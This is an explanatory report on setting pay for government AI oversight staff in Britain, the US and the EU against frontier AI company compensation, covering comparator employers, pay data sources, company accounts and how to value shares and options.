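# Setting the pay of AI regulators against what frontier AI companies pay

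## What a market pay benchmark is, and what AI oversight bodies pay now

A market pay benchmark is an explicit measure of what selected outside employers pay for a job, that a public body uses to set its own staff's pay. Governments more often create one scale of grades for the whole service and fit each job into it. With a benchmark, pay for a public job changes when pay for the same work elsewhere changes.

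Several governments now run oversight bodies that test or regulate the most capable AI models. The case for benchmarking their pay is that they need researchers and engineers who know these models well, and the companies that build the models want the same people. These companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

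### The formula and its terms

The calculation fits on one line:

public pay = benchmark × (1 − discount)

The benchmark is a chosen point, such as the median, in the total compensation that a chosen group of employers (the comparators) gives for a matched job. Matching means comparing a research engineer who tests models with research engineers at the comparators, and a lawyer with lawyers. The discount is the percentage that the public body takes off the benchmark because the job is public service.

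In a hypothetical example, if the median research engineer at the comparators receives £300,000 a year and the government has set a 40 per cent discount, the public body pays £180,000. If the median rises to £350,000, public pay rises to £210,000 without a new argument about the discount.

The discount can also be calculated from existing pay. Any public body that competes with the labs for staff has an implied discount of 1 − (public pay ÷ benchmark), even if nobody chose it, which lets us compare bodies whose pay rules have nothing else in common.

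Pay comparisons depend heavily on what counts as pay. Base pay is the fixed yearly salary in cash, before bonuses, shares and pension. Total compensation is base pay plus bonus and a yearly value for shares and options. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of one company share, which the employee receives after staying long enough and meeting any other conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. If that price is $10, an employee who uses the option when the share trades at $50 gains $40, but the option is not worth using while the share trades below $10. Granted shares or options vest when they become the employee's own, usually over four years. An engineer with 4,000 RSUs vesting evenly over four years would receive 1,000 shares a year and would normally forfeit any unvested RSUs on leaving.

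A benchmark built on base pay alone would be easy to compute, but it would miss the shares that labs grant their staff. Government bodies have no shares to grant, so they can match that part of lab pay only with cash.

### Britain: a civil service salary plus an allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science department and tests advanced models, often before release. It has no regulatory power, so when its staff find a weakness they tell the company, which decides what to do. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

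AISI pays technical staff in two parts. The first is a base salary of the ordinary civil service kind. The second is a "technical talent allowance", which, as the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page explains, is simply part of the monthly pay and carries no restriction on how staff spend it. The scale in force by August 2026 comes from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* notice for research on controlling AI agents:

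| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between two-fifths and half of total pay. Levels 6 and 7, the top two, have the same base salary, so the difference in pay between them is entirely allowance. To justify this arrangement, AISI says the jobs fall outside the government's pay framework for digital and data staff because they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

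Few applicants can expect the £145,000 at the top of the AI Security Institute (AISI) pay scale. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed on 7 June 2026, AISI expected to fill the post at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000, with Level 5 possible for exceptional candidates. Senior leaders are not paid on this scale.

The totals have also stayed the same. A 2025 advert, reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, listed a Level 3 base of £35,720 and a total of £65,000 to £75,000. The base rose to £37,150 by June 2026 and £39,850 by August, but the total did not change because the allowance was cut by the same amount each time.

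The gain to staff was in their pensions. AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to each employee's pension and nothing on the allowance, so the extra £4,130 of base at Level 3 was worth about £1,200 a year in contributions. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600; if the whole £145,000 were base, it would be about £42,000. Across the scale, the pension adds between 14 and 18 per cent to pay, so comparisons with the labs that leave pensions out understate what AISI staff receive.

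In its job adverts, AISI describes salaries as "benchmarked" to the scope of the role and the candidate's experience. This kind of benchmarking places a person on the pay scale, but nothing in the published scale connects it to what outside employers pay.

A lack of funds doesn't seem to explain the present ceiling either. If all of the roughly 100 employees earned the Level 7 rate, their salaries and pension contributions would total under £17 million a year. The government has backed the institute with £360 million, according to The New York Times, and in October 2026 it announced another £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

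AISI does recruit good people on these terms. The New York Times found that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". This is evidence that money does not decide every candidate's choice. But it covers only people who accepted, and it doesn't show how many candidates turned the institute down or how long those who joined will stay.

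### The United States: a stack of ceilings

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). At that point it had no permanent director and had lost staff. The job notices and pay documents from earlier in the year use the old name.

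Most federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades of ten steps each and a supplement for the local cost of labour. Federal law caps these rates at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate pay scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists Level IV at $197,200.

The ceiling means that the top steps of the scale can all pay the same. In Dallas, for example, the last three steps of grade 15 each pay $197,200, according to NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the nuclear regulator's version of the scale.

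NIST has more freedom to set pay than most agencies, but it has the same ceiling. It runs its own system of broad pay bands with raises tied to performance, which it advertises to applicants as a flexibility that helps it recruit and retain staff. In NIST's *2026 sf pay chart* (2026), which covers the San Francisco area, the highest intervals for scientists and engineers begin and end at $197,200, so a manager who moves up from one of these intervals to the next gets no raise.

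Actual vacancies are consistent with this. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) notice, for a team that evaluates cutting-edge AI, offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026) notice, for work on guidelines and standards, offered $85,447 to $187,093. A strong evaluator could therefore start at the legal maximum and get no raises beyond the yearly adjustment to that maximum.

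Agencies can pay more for a few posts by appointing people to senior-level and scientific positions. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for these positions, or up to $209,600 at agencies without a certified appraisal system.

A cap on total pay limits how much bonuses can add. An agency may pay a yearly bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. But salary and bonuses together may not exceed the top rate of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in 2026. An engineer on $197,200 reaches that limit with a bonus of $55,900, about 28 per cent of salary, so permission to pay 50 per cent adds little for the people an agency would most want to use it for. OPM can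 let particular posts exceed the limit through "critical position pay", and the think tank is one of several proponents of wider exemptions.

CAISI also hires cyber experts under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the usual selection procedure. CAISI's notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates" as the legal reason. Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring but does not change the salary.

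The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 a year, using pay reports from the website Levels.fyi. The General Schedule ceiling is about 61 per cent below a $500,000 benchmark, and the limit on salary plus bonuses is about 49 per cent below it. These are minimum gaps, since the median is higher than $500,000 and most staff earn less than the ceiling. They also depend on a single figure for software engineers in general, and a benchmark for model evaluators would need a closer match.

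A higher pay ceiling would not be enough by itself for CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, and paying about fifty people $197,200 each would use up all of it, leaving nothing for pensions or computing.

### The European Union: one set of grades for everyone

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it is a regulator and can investigate and fine companies. Its staff work under the Commission's employment rules and are paid on the Commission's general salary grades.

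*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the Act handles autonomous AI systems, reports that the office had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140. It attributes the office's hiring trouble partly to pay, and also to slow procedures and pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

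Senior technical staff earn base pay of roughly $52,000 to $109,000, depending on grade. Gardhouse and colleagues give the same range for the office's policy and legal officers. So the Commission has no equivalent of AISI's allowance, and someone who can analyse a frontier model in depth earns the same as a policy officer of the same grade, although their job prospects outside the Commission are very different.

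### The gap in base pay

The same study compares pay at these bodies with pay at METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, and at the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The figures are base pay for senior technical roles, in US dollars. The last column shows the midpoint of each range divided by the midpoint for the companies, which is a crude substitute for comparing medians.

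| Employer | Base pay | Midpoint relative to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | 24% |
| AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | 45% |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | 81% |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–$422,000, some roles above $724,000 | 100% |

The best-paid senior engineer at the AI Office earns less than the lowest-paid one at AISI, and AISI's range ends below where METR's begins. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the AI Office cannot match the companies, but criticize it for not matching other public institutions. That is a smaller problem than the one a market benchmark addresses. The Commission could close most of the pay gap with AISI by adding an allowance like the British one, without considering what the companies pay.

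METR is the more informative case for a benchmark because it sells no AI models and does much the same work as the government testers, yet its pay range overlaps with the companies'. Evaluating AI for the public good evidently doesn't have to mean earning half of what the companies pay. Location may explain some of this, since METR hires in the Californian market and the company figures come mainly from London, Dublin and Munich.

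The companies' European offices pay lawyers and policy staff about $199,000 to $290,000, while AISI pays $49,000 to $74,000 for policy roles and $58,000 to $101,000 for legal ones. By the same midpoint arithmetic, AISI's policy staff earn about 25 per cent of the company level and its lawyers about 33 per cent, against 45 per cent for technical staff. AISI's policy range even tops out below that of the AI Office. The allowance has narrowed the gap only for the staff it covers, which is a reason to match jobs one by one rather than apply a single multiple to a whole institution.

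The numbers are rough. The company figures come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, websites that collect pay reports from employees, and the AI Office figures come from the Commission's 2024 pay update. The AISI range converts to about £94,000 to £130,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used, so it leaves out Level 7, which would be about $195,000. Base pay also excludes pensions, allowances and tax, which differ between Brussels and London. Errors of this size could move AISI's 45 per cent by several points, but the AI Office would still be far below the companies.

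The larger omission has the opposite effect. All these figures leave out shares and options, which the companies grant and the public bodies do not, so the implied discounts in total compensation must be larger than the table suggests. Company accounts, which show average pay across a whole workforce, offer one check on how much larger.

Anyone who wants to turn the formula into a pay scale first has to decide which employers to compare with and how to find out what they pay, then how to value shares and options and how large the discount should be. After that, the regulator needs a legal form that permits such pay, and someone has to set the benchmark, fund it and revise it as the market moves.

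## Choosing the employers to compare with and finding out what they pay

The right employers to compare with depend on the jobs the oversight body has to fill. These include research scientists, engineers who build and run evaluations, security specialists, lawyers and policy officers. Frontier labs hire all of them, but a research scientist who studies frontier models has few other potential employers, while a lawyer or a security specialist could work in almost any large industry.

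### Matching the jobs

Research scientists have close counterparts at the labs. The job in the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, involves choosing research questions, designing experiments and taking responsibility for the conclusions. The team looks for ways around the safeguards on frontier models and works alongside former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's alignment researchers in London, who work on making models behave as intended, also build and run machine-learning experiments. The salary in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) advert was £250,000 to £270,000.

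Evaluation engineers are harder to match because the labs use the same title for different work. At AISI, a research engineer builds the systems and code that let experiments run at scale. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* advert offers £260,000 to £630,000 for keeping the training of the company's main models running, with evening and weekend work during launches. An oversight body that matched on title alone could take £630,000 as the top of the market for people who test models, when the alignment post, which is closer to testing, stopped at £270,000. Some engineers could do either job and so could earn the larger salary. But the benchmark is supposed to price a job, and the job's duties are a better guide to its price than the most the holder could earn in another one.

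Many employers besides the labs hire security staff. In its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is looking for a strong software engineer who can secure cloud systems but need not be a career security specialist. Banks, cloud providers and security firms want the same skills. AISI pays these engineers on the same scale as its researchers.

Most British government lawyers work for the Government Legal Department, which has a team that advises AISI's parent department, according to Jobsgopublic's *Data and Information Lawyer* notice. Lawyers who leave government usually go to law firms or company legal teams, but those who specialise in AI regulation could also work for the labs. The post in Anthropic's *Policy Counsel, EMEA* advert involves analysing AI legislation and helping to draft policy positions, and Anthropic prefers candidates with at least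 six years' legal experience. The public post closest in seniority is probably the one in the Government Legal Department's *Senior Lawyer, DfTLA x 8* notice.

Policy officers' alternatives are mostly in other departments, consultancies or trade bodies, but the labs also recruit from government. Anthropic's *Policy Advisor, UK* advert asked for seven or more years in policy roles "either in government or the private sector". The table compares that post with the one in the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* notice. The last column divides the midpoint of the public-sector pay range by the midpoint of Anthropic's, excluding shares and pensions.

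| Public post | Public pay | Anthropic post in London | Salary | Public pay relative to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI researcher, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | Alignment researcher | £250,000–£270,000 | 35% |
| Senior government lawyer | £74,960–£76,405 | Policy counsel | £200,000–£240,000 | 34% |
| AISI strategy lead | £54,415–£64,995 | Policy adviser | £165,000–£185,000 | 34% |

Each of the three public posts pays about a third of the Anthropic salary it is compared with. The similarity is partly luck, because the percentages depend on the seniority of the posts chosen. If the right match for the alignment researcher is AISI's Level 5, the first figure rises to 42 per cent. If the right match for the policy counsel is the more junior post in the Government Legal Department's *Information Lawyer, MOJLA x 2* notice, at £51,241 to £61,200, the second falls to 26 per cent. A mistake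 of one grade therefore changes the result by about eight percentage points, even when the employers stay the same.

### Four possible sets of comparators

The narrowest choice is to compare with frontier labs only. The argument for this is that oversight bodies and labs want to hire the same people, so the labs' pay is what matters. Frontier labs are also the easiest set of employers to define.

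The main objection to using frontier AI companies as a comparison is that their pay reflects a bidding war among a few firms rather than a market rate. In 2025 Meta began offering top researchers and executives at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, and OpenAI gave some of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Pay like this partly reflects what a company gains by weakening a rival. A government testing body doesn't gain in that way, so it has no reason to match it.

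Supporters of a labs-only benchmark can reply that staff do leave for the labs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) clearly worries about this. Its *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* notice describes "a labour market that looks very different from most of the Civil Service" and names pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. A count of how many staff leave AISI and where they go next would be better evidence than the notice.

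Even with such a count, the reply would be a good reason to include the labs but a poor reason to follow their highest offers. Meta's huge packages went to people who lead model development, while Anthropic offered its London alignment researchers a salary of £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. An evaluator who leaves AISI is much more likely to get an offer like Anthropic's. A benchmark can include the labs and still use a statistic that extreme offers don't affect.

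Including large technology firms alongside the labs makes the benchmark steadier, since no single company's retention bonus can move it far. It also makes the benchmark more suitable for security and software engineers, whom these firms hire in large numbers. The two groups overlap, because Google and Meta are both frontier labs and large technology firms.

These firms pay well, but much less than the labs. Staff at the British arm of Stripe, the payments company, earned an average salary of £180,800 in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Stripe UK employees paid average salary of £180,800 in 2025* (2026). The newspaper reports average total compensation of £325,000, although its figures for staff costs and headcount give about £296,000 per person. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, granted its British staff shares worth £44.7 million in the year to January 2025, according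 to City AM's *Nvidia* report. That is about £123,000 for each of 364 people.

Many of the people in this set do unrelated work, which is its weakness. Most of Stripe's 340 British staff are in sales. Job matching deals with that where the data allow it, but large firms can also outweigh the labs in pooled data. If a survey pooled everyone at Stripe UK, Nvidia UK and OpenAI's British arm, which had 110 staff in 2025, OpenAI would supply fewer than one person in seven. Taking the median of the company medians avoids this by counting each employer once.

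A wide basket would add nonprofit evaluators, universities, research institutes and security firms. It comes closest to covering all the places testers might otherwise work, and AISI does recruit from universities as well as labs. But pay varies so much among these employers that the result depends on which ones are included. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, offers base pay that overlaps with the labs'. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a security research post in 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465, well below the £65,000 at which AISI's technical scale begins. It also offered £96,000 to £115,000 for an AI research post, close to AISI's Level 5.

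AISI already pays the market rate if the Turing Institute's figures are the only comparison. A finance ministry that wanted to leave pay unchanged could reach the same conclusion by filling the basket with publicly funded research bodies. The wide basket is safe from this kind of manipulation only if someone fixes the employers and their weights before seeing the resulting pay figure.

Finally, an oversight body could copy the pay scales of other regulators that pay well, such as those in finance. These scales are usually public, the regulators' lawyers and investigators do comparable work, and a minister can defend paying one public servant the same as another. Matching AISI's pay would nearly double the midpoint of the EU AI Office's technical pay, but the same comparison would not raise pay at AISI.

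Using other regulators' pay as the benchmark also risks discounting twice. A regulator's pay scale already includes the discount its government chose for public service. If a financial regulator pays 40 per cent below its market and an AI oversight body then takes 40 per cent off the financial regulator's scale, the oversight body's staff receive 36 per cent of the market rate. Other regulators' pay is therefore useful for checking the final result, but should not go into the formula.

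For technical jobs, the best of the four comparison groups seems to be labs plus large technology firms, with each employer counted once. It includes the employers that oversight bodies most fear losing people to, without letting three or four of them determine the pay benchmark alone. Lawyers and most policy officers need a separate list, in which law firms or consultancies matter more than chip makers.

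### Sources of pay data

Job adverts are free, current and specific to a post, and for London they are the best public source on what the labs pay for each job. They usually leave out shares, and the salary ranges they give can be very wide. The top of Anthropic's £260,000 to £630,000 range is 2.4 times the bottom, and an outsider cannot tell where in that range most people are paid.

The ranges also change quickly. An earlier advert for the same post, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, gave a range of £250,000 to £435,000. The bottom has since risen by 4 per cent and the top by 45 per cent. A benchmark built on midpoints would have risen by 30 per cent, even if the typical engineer's pay had hardly changed. Anthropic also changed its description of the range from "base compensation" to "compensation", so the two ranges may not cover quite the same kinds of pay.

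Copies of adverts are less reliable. The job site JobLeads listed Anthropic's policy adviser post at £80,000 to £100,000, about half the £165,000 to £185,000 in the company's own advert. An official who collected figures from job sites without checking the original adverts could badly misjudge market pay.

US work-visa filings are more reliable about individual posts, because employers who sponsor foreign staff must report the pay to the government. *Salaries for OpenAI staff have been revealed due to a federal filing* (Reid, 2026) lists base pay of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists, $210,000 to $460,000 for research engineers and $310,000 to $325,000 for security engineers. AISI's maximum of £145,000 (about $195,000) is 63 per cent of OpenAI's lowest listed security salary.

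These filings cover only base pay, without bonuses or shares, and only foreign hires. Inc. Russia counts a little over 160 positions in the OpenAI data across four quarters, about 4 per cent of a workforce of 4,000. Since September 2025 the company has had to pay $100,000 for each application for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. That gives it a reason to sponsor mainly people it values highly, which would push the figures up.

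American salaries may not be a good guide to European ones either. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that one Silicon Valley software engineer costs as much as three or four equally good ones in Europe, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. The difference looks smaller at the labs. Anthropic's London alignment salary converts to roughly $335,000 to $360,000, well within OpenAI's American range for research scientists.

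On self-reported pay sites such as Levels.fyi and Glassdoor, employees can enter their title and level along with the bonuses and shares that adverts and visa filings leave out. But contributors are self-selected, and the sites have limited ways to check what they enter. A rare job in one city may have only a handful of reports. When a company's valuation doubles in a year, a report of share pay from the year before is badly out of date.

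A commissioned survey is the most promising source. A pay consultancy gives each employer a set of standard job descriptions. The employer matches its staff to them and reports what each person receives, and the consultancy returns medians and quartiles. The survey can cover base pay, bonuses and shares for one job at one level of seniority. But it only works if the labs take part, and they have little reason to help a body that wants to recruit their staff. With three or four labs in the sample, a published median could also nearly reveal one company's pay, and sharing such data carries legal risks under competition law.

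AISI has begun to collect its own evidence on pay. Its pay and reward lead, on a salary of £44,620, is to maintain its pay data, "market intelligence, and benchmarking". OpenAI's *Lead Comp Partner EMEA* (2026) advertised a comparable post, also in London, at £140,000 plus shares. The AISI salary is 32 per cent of the OpenAI salary. The OpenAI job may be more senior, but the ratio is close to those for researchers, lawyers and policy staff.

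### What the company accounts show

British companies must file yearly accounts that include wages, share awards and the number of staff. Anyone can read these on the Companies House public register without the company's cooperation. Unlike job adverts and visa filings, the accounts cover share awards, and filing false figures has legal consequences.

OpenAI's British arm attracted wide press coverage in October 2026 when its 2025 accounts appeared. It had spent £87.4 million on wages, £167.8 million on share awards and £2.8 million on pensions and other benefits, for an average of 110 staff, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Anthropic's British arm spent £12.3 million on wages and £9.6 million on share awards in 2024 for 43 staff, according to City AM's *Anthropic* report. Anthropic's Irish company, which has hired for sales, legal and finance,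 recorded €4.9 million in salaries and €8.4 million in share awards in 2025 for an average of 22 staff, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026). Dividing by headcount gives these averages:

| Company and year | Wages per head | Shares per head | Wages and shares per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | £795,000 | £1,525,000 | £2,320,000 |
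| Anthropic UK, 2024 | £286,000 | £223,000 | £509,000 |
| Anthropic Ireland, 2025 | €223,000 | €382,000 | €605,000 |

The share figures are the cost the companies booked for the year, not money employees received, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains. Valuing such awards is a separate problem, but the wages alone are far above what any oversight body pays.

On the same basis, OpenAI paid a little over twice as much per head as Anthropic in Britain in 2024. The ratio is about four to one in the figures usually quoted, which count different costs and cover different years. The quoted figure for Anthropic UK is almost £560,000, rather than £509,000, because City AM divided total staff costs, including employer social security and pensions, by headcount. OpenAI UK's £2.3 million leaves out social security and is for 2025. According to Xataka, OpenAI UK's average rose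 by 109 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so in 2024 it was about £1.1 million.

OpenAI as a whole has a similar average, which the Wall Street Journal put at $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee for 2025, across about 4,000 employees (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The data came from 2025 projections that OpenAI had shown to investors, not from final accounts (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). The projection fits other reported numbers. At $1.5 million each, stock compensation for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion, which is 46 per cent of OpenAI's $13 billion revenue in 2025, the same share that the Journal reported.

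This worldwide average and the London average are both about 1.5 million, but the first is in dollars and the second is in pounds. The London average is about $2 million, a third above the worldwide one. The most likely reason is the mix of jobs. *OpenAI UK Ltd Posts £2.3m Average Pay for 110 Staff* (Haines, 2026) reports that London is OpenAI's largest research hub outside the United States, so researchers probably make up more of the staff there than elsewhere.

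### Why a mean across all staff misleads

The mix of jobs also skews the averages for the London office. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) notes that OpenAI's highest packages go to researchers who develop its most advanced models, while its London sales, marketing and government affairs staff presumably earn much less. The pay specialist's £140,000 salary is less than a fifth of the office's average wage. If an oversight body used the £2.3 million average as its benchmark, it would greatly overpay its lawyers and might still pay a few researchers less than the market rate.

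A second problem is skew, meaning that a few very high earners pull the mean far above what most people get. Suppose that 20 of OpenAI's 110 London staff received £9 million each and the other 90 received £833,000 each. The total would be £255 million and the mean £2.3 million, as in the accounts. If instead 10 people received £12 million each and the other 100 received £1.35 million each, the total and the mean would be the same, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, would be £1.35 million rather than £833,000. Both distributions are invented, and both fit the published totals.

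OpenAI UK's average wage of £795,000 is well above the highest base salary in the American visa data, $685,000 (about £510,000). Unless London salaries are far higher than American ones, the wage total must include large cash bonuses. The one-off bonuses of August 2025 could explain part of the difference, if London staff received them. In that case, a benchmark based on the 2025 accounts would permanently build an emergency payment from a single year into public salaries.

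Fast growth makes the averages unstable in other ways. OpenAI UK doubled its average headcount in 2025, from 55 to 110. Anthropic Ireland had an average of 22 staff that year but had hired 85 by March 2026, so the accounts it published in November described a much smaller office than it had by then. Anthropic's worldwide personnel spending varies widely between quarters. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that the company spent $1.711 billion in its latest reported quarter, $1.857 billion in the one before and $4.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026, which leaves about $1.2 billion for the first quarter. Multiplying a single quarter by four could give a yearly personnel cost anywhere from $4.9 billion to $7.4 billion.

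The median for a matched job avoids most of these problems. If five research engineers receive £220,000, £240,000, £260,000, £300,000 and £2 million, their mean pay is £604,000 and their median pay is £260,000. If a rival's offer pushes the top package to £10 million, the mean rises to about £2.2 million but the median stays the same. So using the median largely answers the objection about bidding wars, as long as the bidding is for a few stars. If the labs raise pay for everyone, the median rises too, as it should, because the market rate has risen.

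A regulator could choose a quartile instead. The upper quartile is the level that a quarter of job holders exceed, and it would make sense for a team that has to find problems that a lab's best engineers missed. The lower quartile might be enough for a job that requires only competence. Either is easier to defend than a mean, but both need pay data for individual people, which company accounts don't contain. The accounts are still useful for checking a survey. If a survey implied that London lab staff received almost nothing in shares, the filings would show that it was wrong.

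### An invented example

Suppose an oversight body wants to benchmark the pay of a senior research engineer who evaluates models. The figures here are invented. Each is one employer's median total compensation for the matched job, with shares valued the same way for every employer.

- Three frontier labs pay £420,000, £520,000 and £900,000.
- Four large technology firms pay £210,000, £240,000, £280,000 and £330,000.
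- Six other employers pay £70,000 and £85,000 (universities), £110,000, £130,000 and £150,000 (security firms), and £180,000 (a nonprofit evaluator).

The benchmark is the median of the employers' figures. The table also shows the mean, the effect of losing one lab's data, and the salary after a 40 per cent public-service discount.

| Comparator set | Median | Mean | Median if the £420,000 lab withdraws | Public pay at a 40% discount |
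|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs only | £520,000 | £613,000 | £710,000 | £312,000 |
| Labs and large technology firms | £330,000 | £414,000 | £305,000 | £198,000 |
| Wide basket | £210,000 | £279,000 | £195,000 | £126,000 |

If the highest-paying lab doubled its pay to £1.8 million, none of the medians would change, but the labs-only mean would rise by £300,000. However, the labs-only median would jump by £190,000 if one lab stopped supplying data, while the medians of the two larger sets would move by £25,000 or less. A company that disliked its regulator could cause that jump, or threaten to, by declining to fill in a survey.

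The choice of comparators also affects public pay more than most disagreements about the discount would. At a discount of 40 per cent, public pay is £312,000 with the labs alone and £126,000 with the wide basket, which is below AISI's present maximum of £145,000. The government would have to raise the discount to 76 per cent to reach the lower salary with the labs-only benchmark.

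## Putting a value on shares and options

The method of valuing shares can change public pay even more than the choice of comparators does. A lab engineer might have base pay of $350,000, about what Anthropic offers its London alignment researchers, and a grant of $400,000 in shares that vest over four years. Without the shares, the benchmark is $350,000 a year. If the shares rose as much as Anthropic's did between June 2025 and November 2026, including them at their later value would raise the benchmark to about $1.89 million a year. At a 40 per cent public-service discount, the government would pay $210,000 under the first benchmark and $1.13 million under the second.

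Shares have this effect because they are a large part of lab pay. They made up 44 per cent of the combined value of wages and shares at Anthropic's British arm in 2024 and 66 per cent at OpenAI's in 2025. Their price can also change many times over between the day an employee accepts a job and the day they can sell.

A public body could leave shares out, count their value on the day they are granted, count the cash a cautious employee would accept instead, or count what past grants turned out to be worth.

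### Leaving shares out

Counting only salary and cash bonuses is simple. Every figure is money somebody received, a finance ministry can check it, and nobody has to guess what a private company is worth. Shares in start-ups also often end up worthless, so there is some sense in leaving them out.

A benchmark that counts only cash depends on how an employer divides its pay between cash and shares. A lab that pays $450,000 in cash looks 29 per cent more generous than one that pays $350,000 in cash and $100,000 a year in shares. A lab could also freeze salaries and double its share grants without changing the benchmark. Even support staff at the labs receive shares. A 2024 Anthropic advert for an administrative post described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Cash pay is therefore a minimum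 for the benchmark and is probably well below what candidates think they are being offered.

### Counting the value on the day of the grant

This method multiplies the number of shares by their value on the day of the grant, then divides by the number of years they take to vest.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 provides real prices for an example. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received 1,717,000 RSUs worth $9.26 million on 12 June 2025, according to Financial Express (2026), which took the figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed that October. That is $5.39 per RSU. An engineer's package can't be estimated from a chief executive's, but the share price is the same for both. At $5.39, a $400,000 grant contains about 74,200 RSUs. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years (NDTV Profit, 2026), so the engineer would earn about 18,500 a year, worth $100,000.

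Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026), so earlier share prices need to be divided by ten. The prospectus figures already reflect the split. Forge Global's *anthropic stock* page still shows the May 2026 funding round at $589.01 a share, which is $58.90 after the split.

The main argument for grant-date value is that it comes closest to the bargain the two sides struck. In June 2025 neither the lab nor the engineer knew what the shares would fetch at listing. The engineer took the job for $350,000 in cash and about $100,000 a year in shares.

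A survey can still misstate pay if it counts only the grants made in one year. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 and no new equity in 2025, so his reported pay for 2025 was $720,250, even though about 5.8 million of the 2024 options vested that year. Grants can also overlap. An employee who receives $400,000 in shares every year has four grants vesting at once by the fourth year, worth $400,000 a year in total. A benchmark for new recruits should count the first grant, while one for experienced staff should count everything that vests in the year, at its grant-date value.

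Company accounts also use grant-date values, but they can leave out a class of award. Anthropic's RSUs vest only if the employee stays long enough and the company goes public. Anthropic did not treat a listing as probable, so by 30 June 2026 it had booked no expense for these RSUs, according to NDTV Profit. If it had listed on that date, it would have booked $2.9 billion immediately and had $23.7 billion left to book later. If Anthropic's Irish subsidiary followed the same rule, the €382,000 per head that it recorded for share awards in 2025 is too low.

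After June the board approved about 91 million more RSUs worth $5.8 billion, or roughly $64 each, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). If Anthropic had divided them equally among its 5,300 staff, each would have received about $1.09 million, or $274,000 a year over four years. The real distribution is surely much less equal, but a $400,000 grant looks small next to the $1.09 million average.

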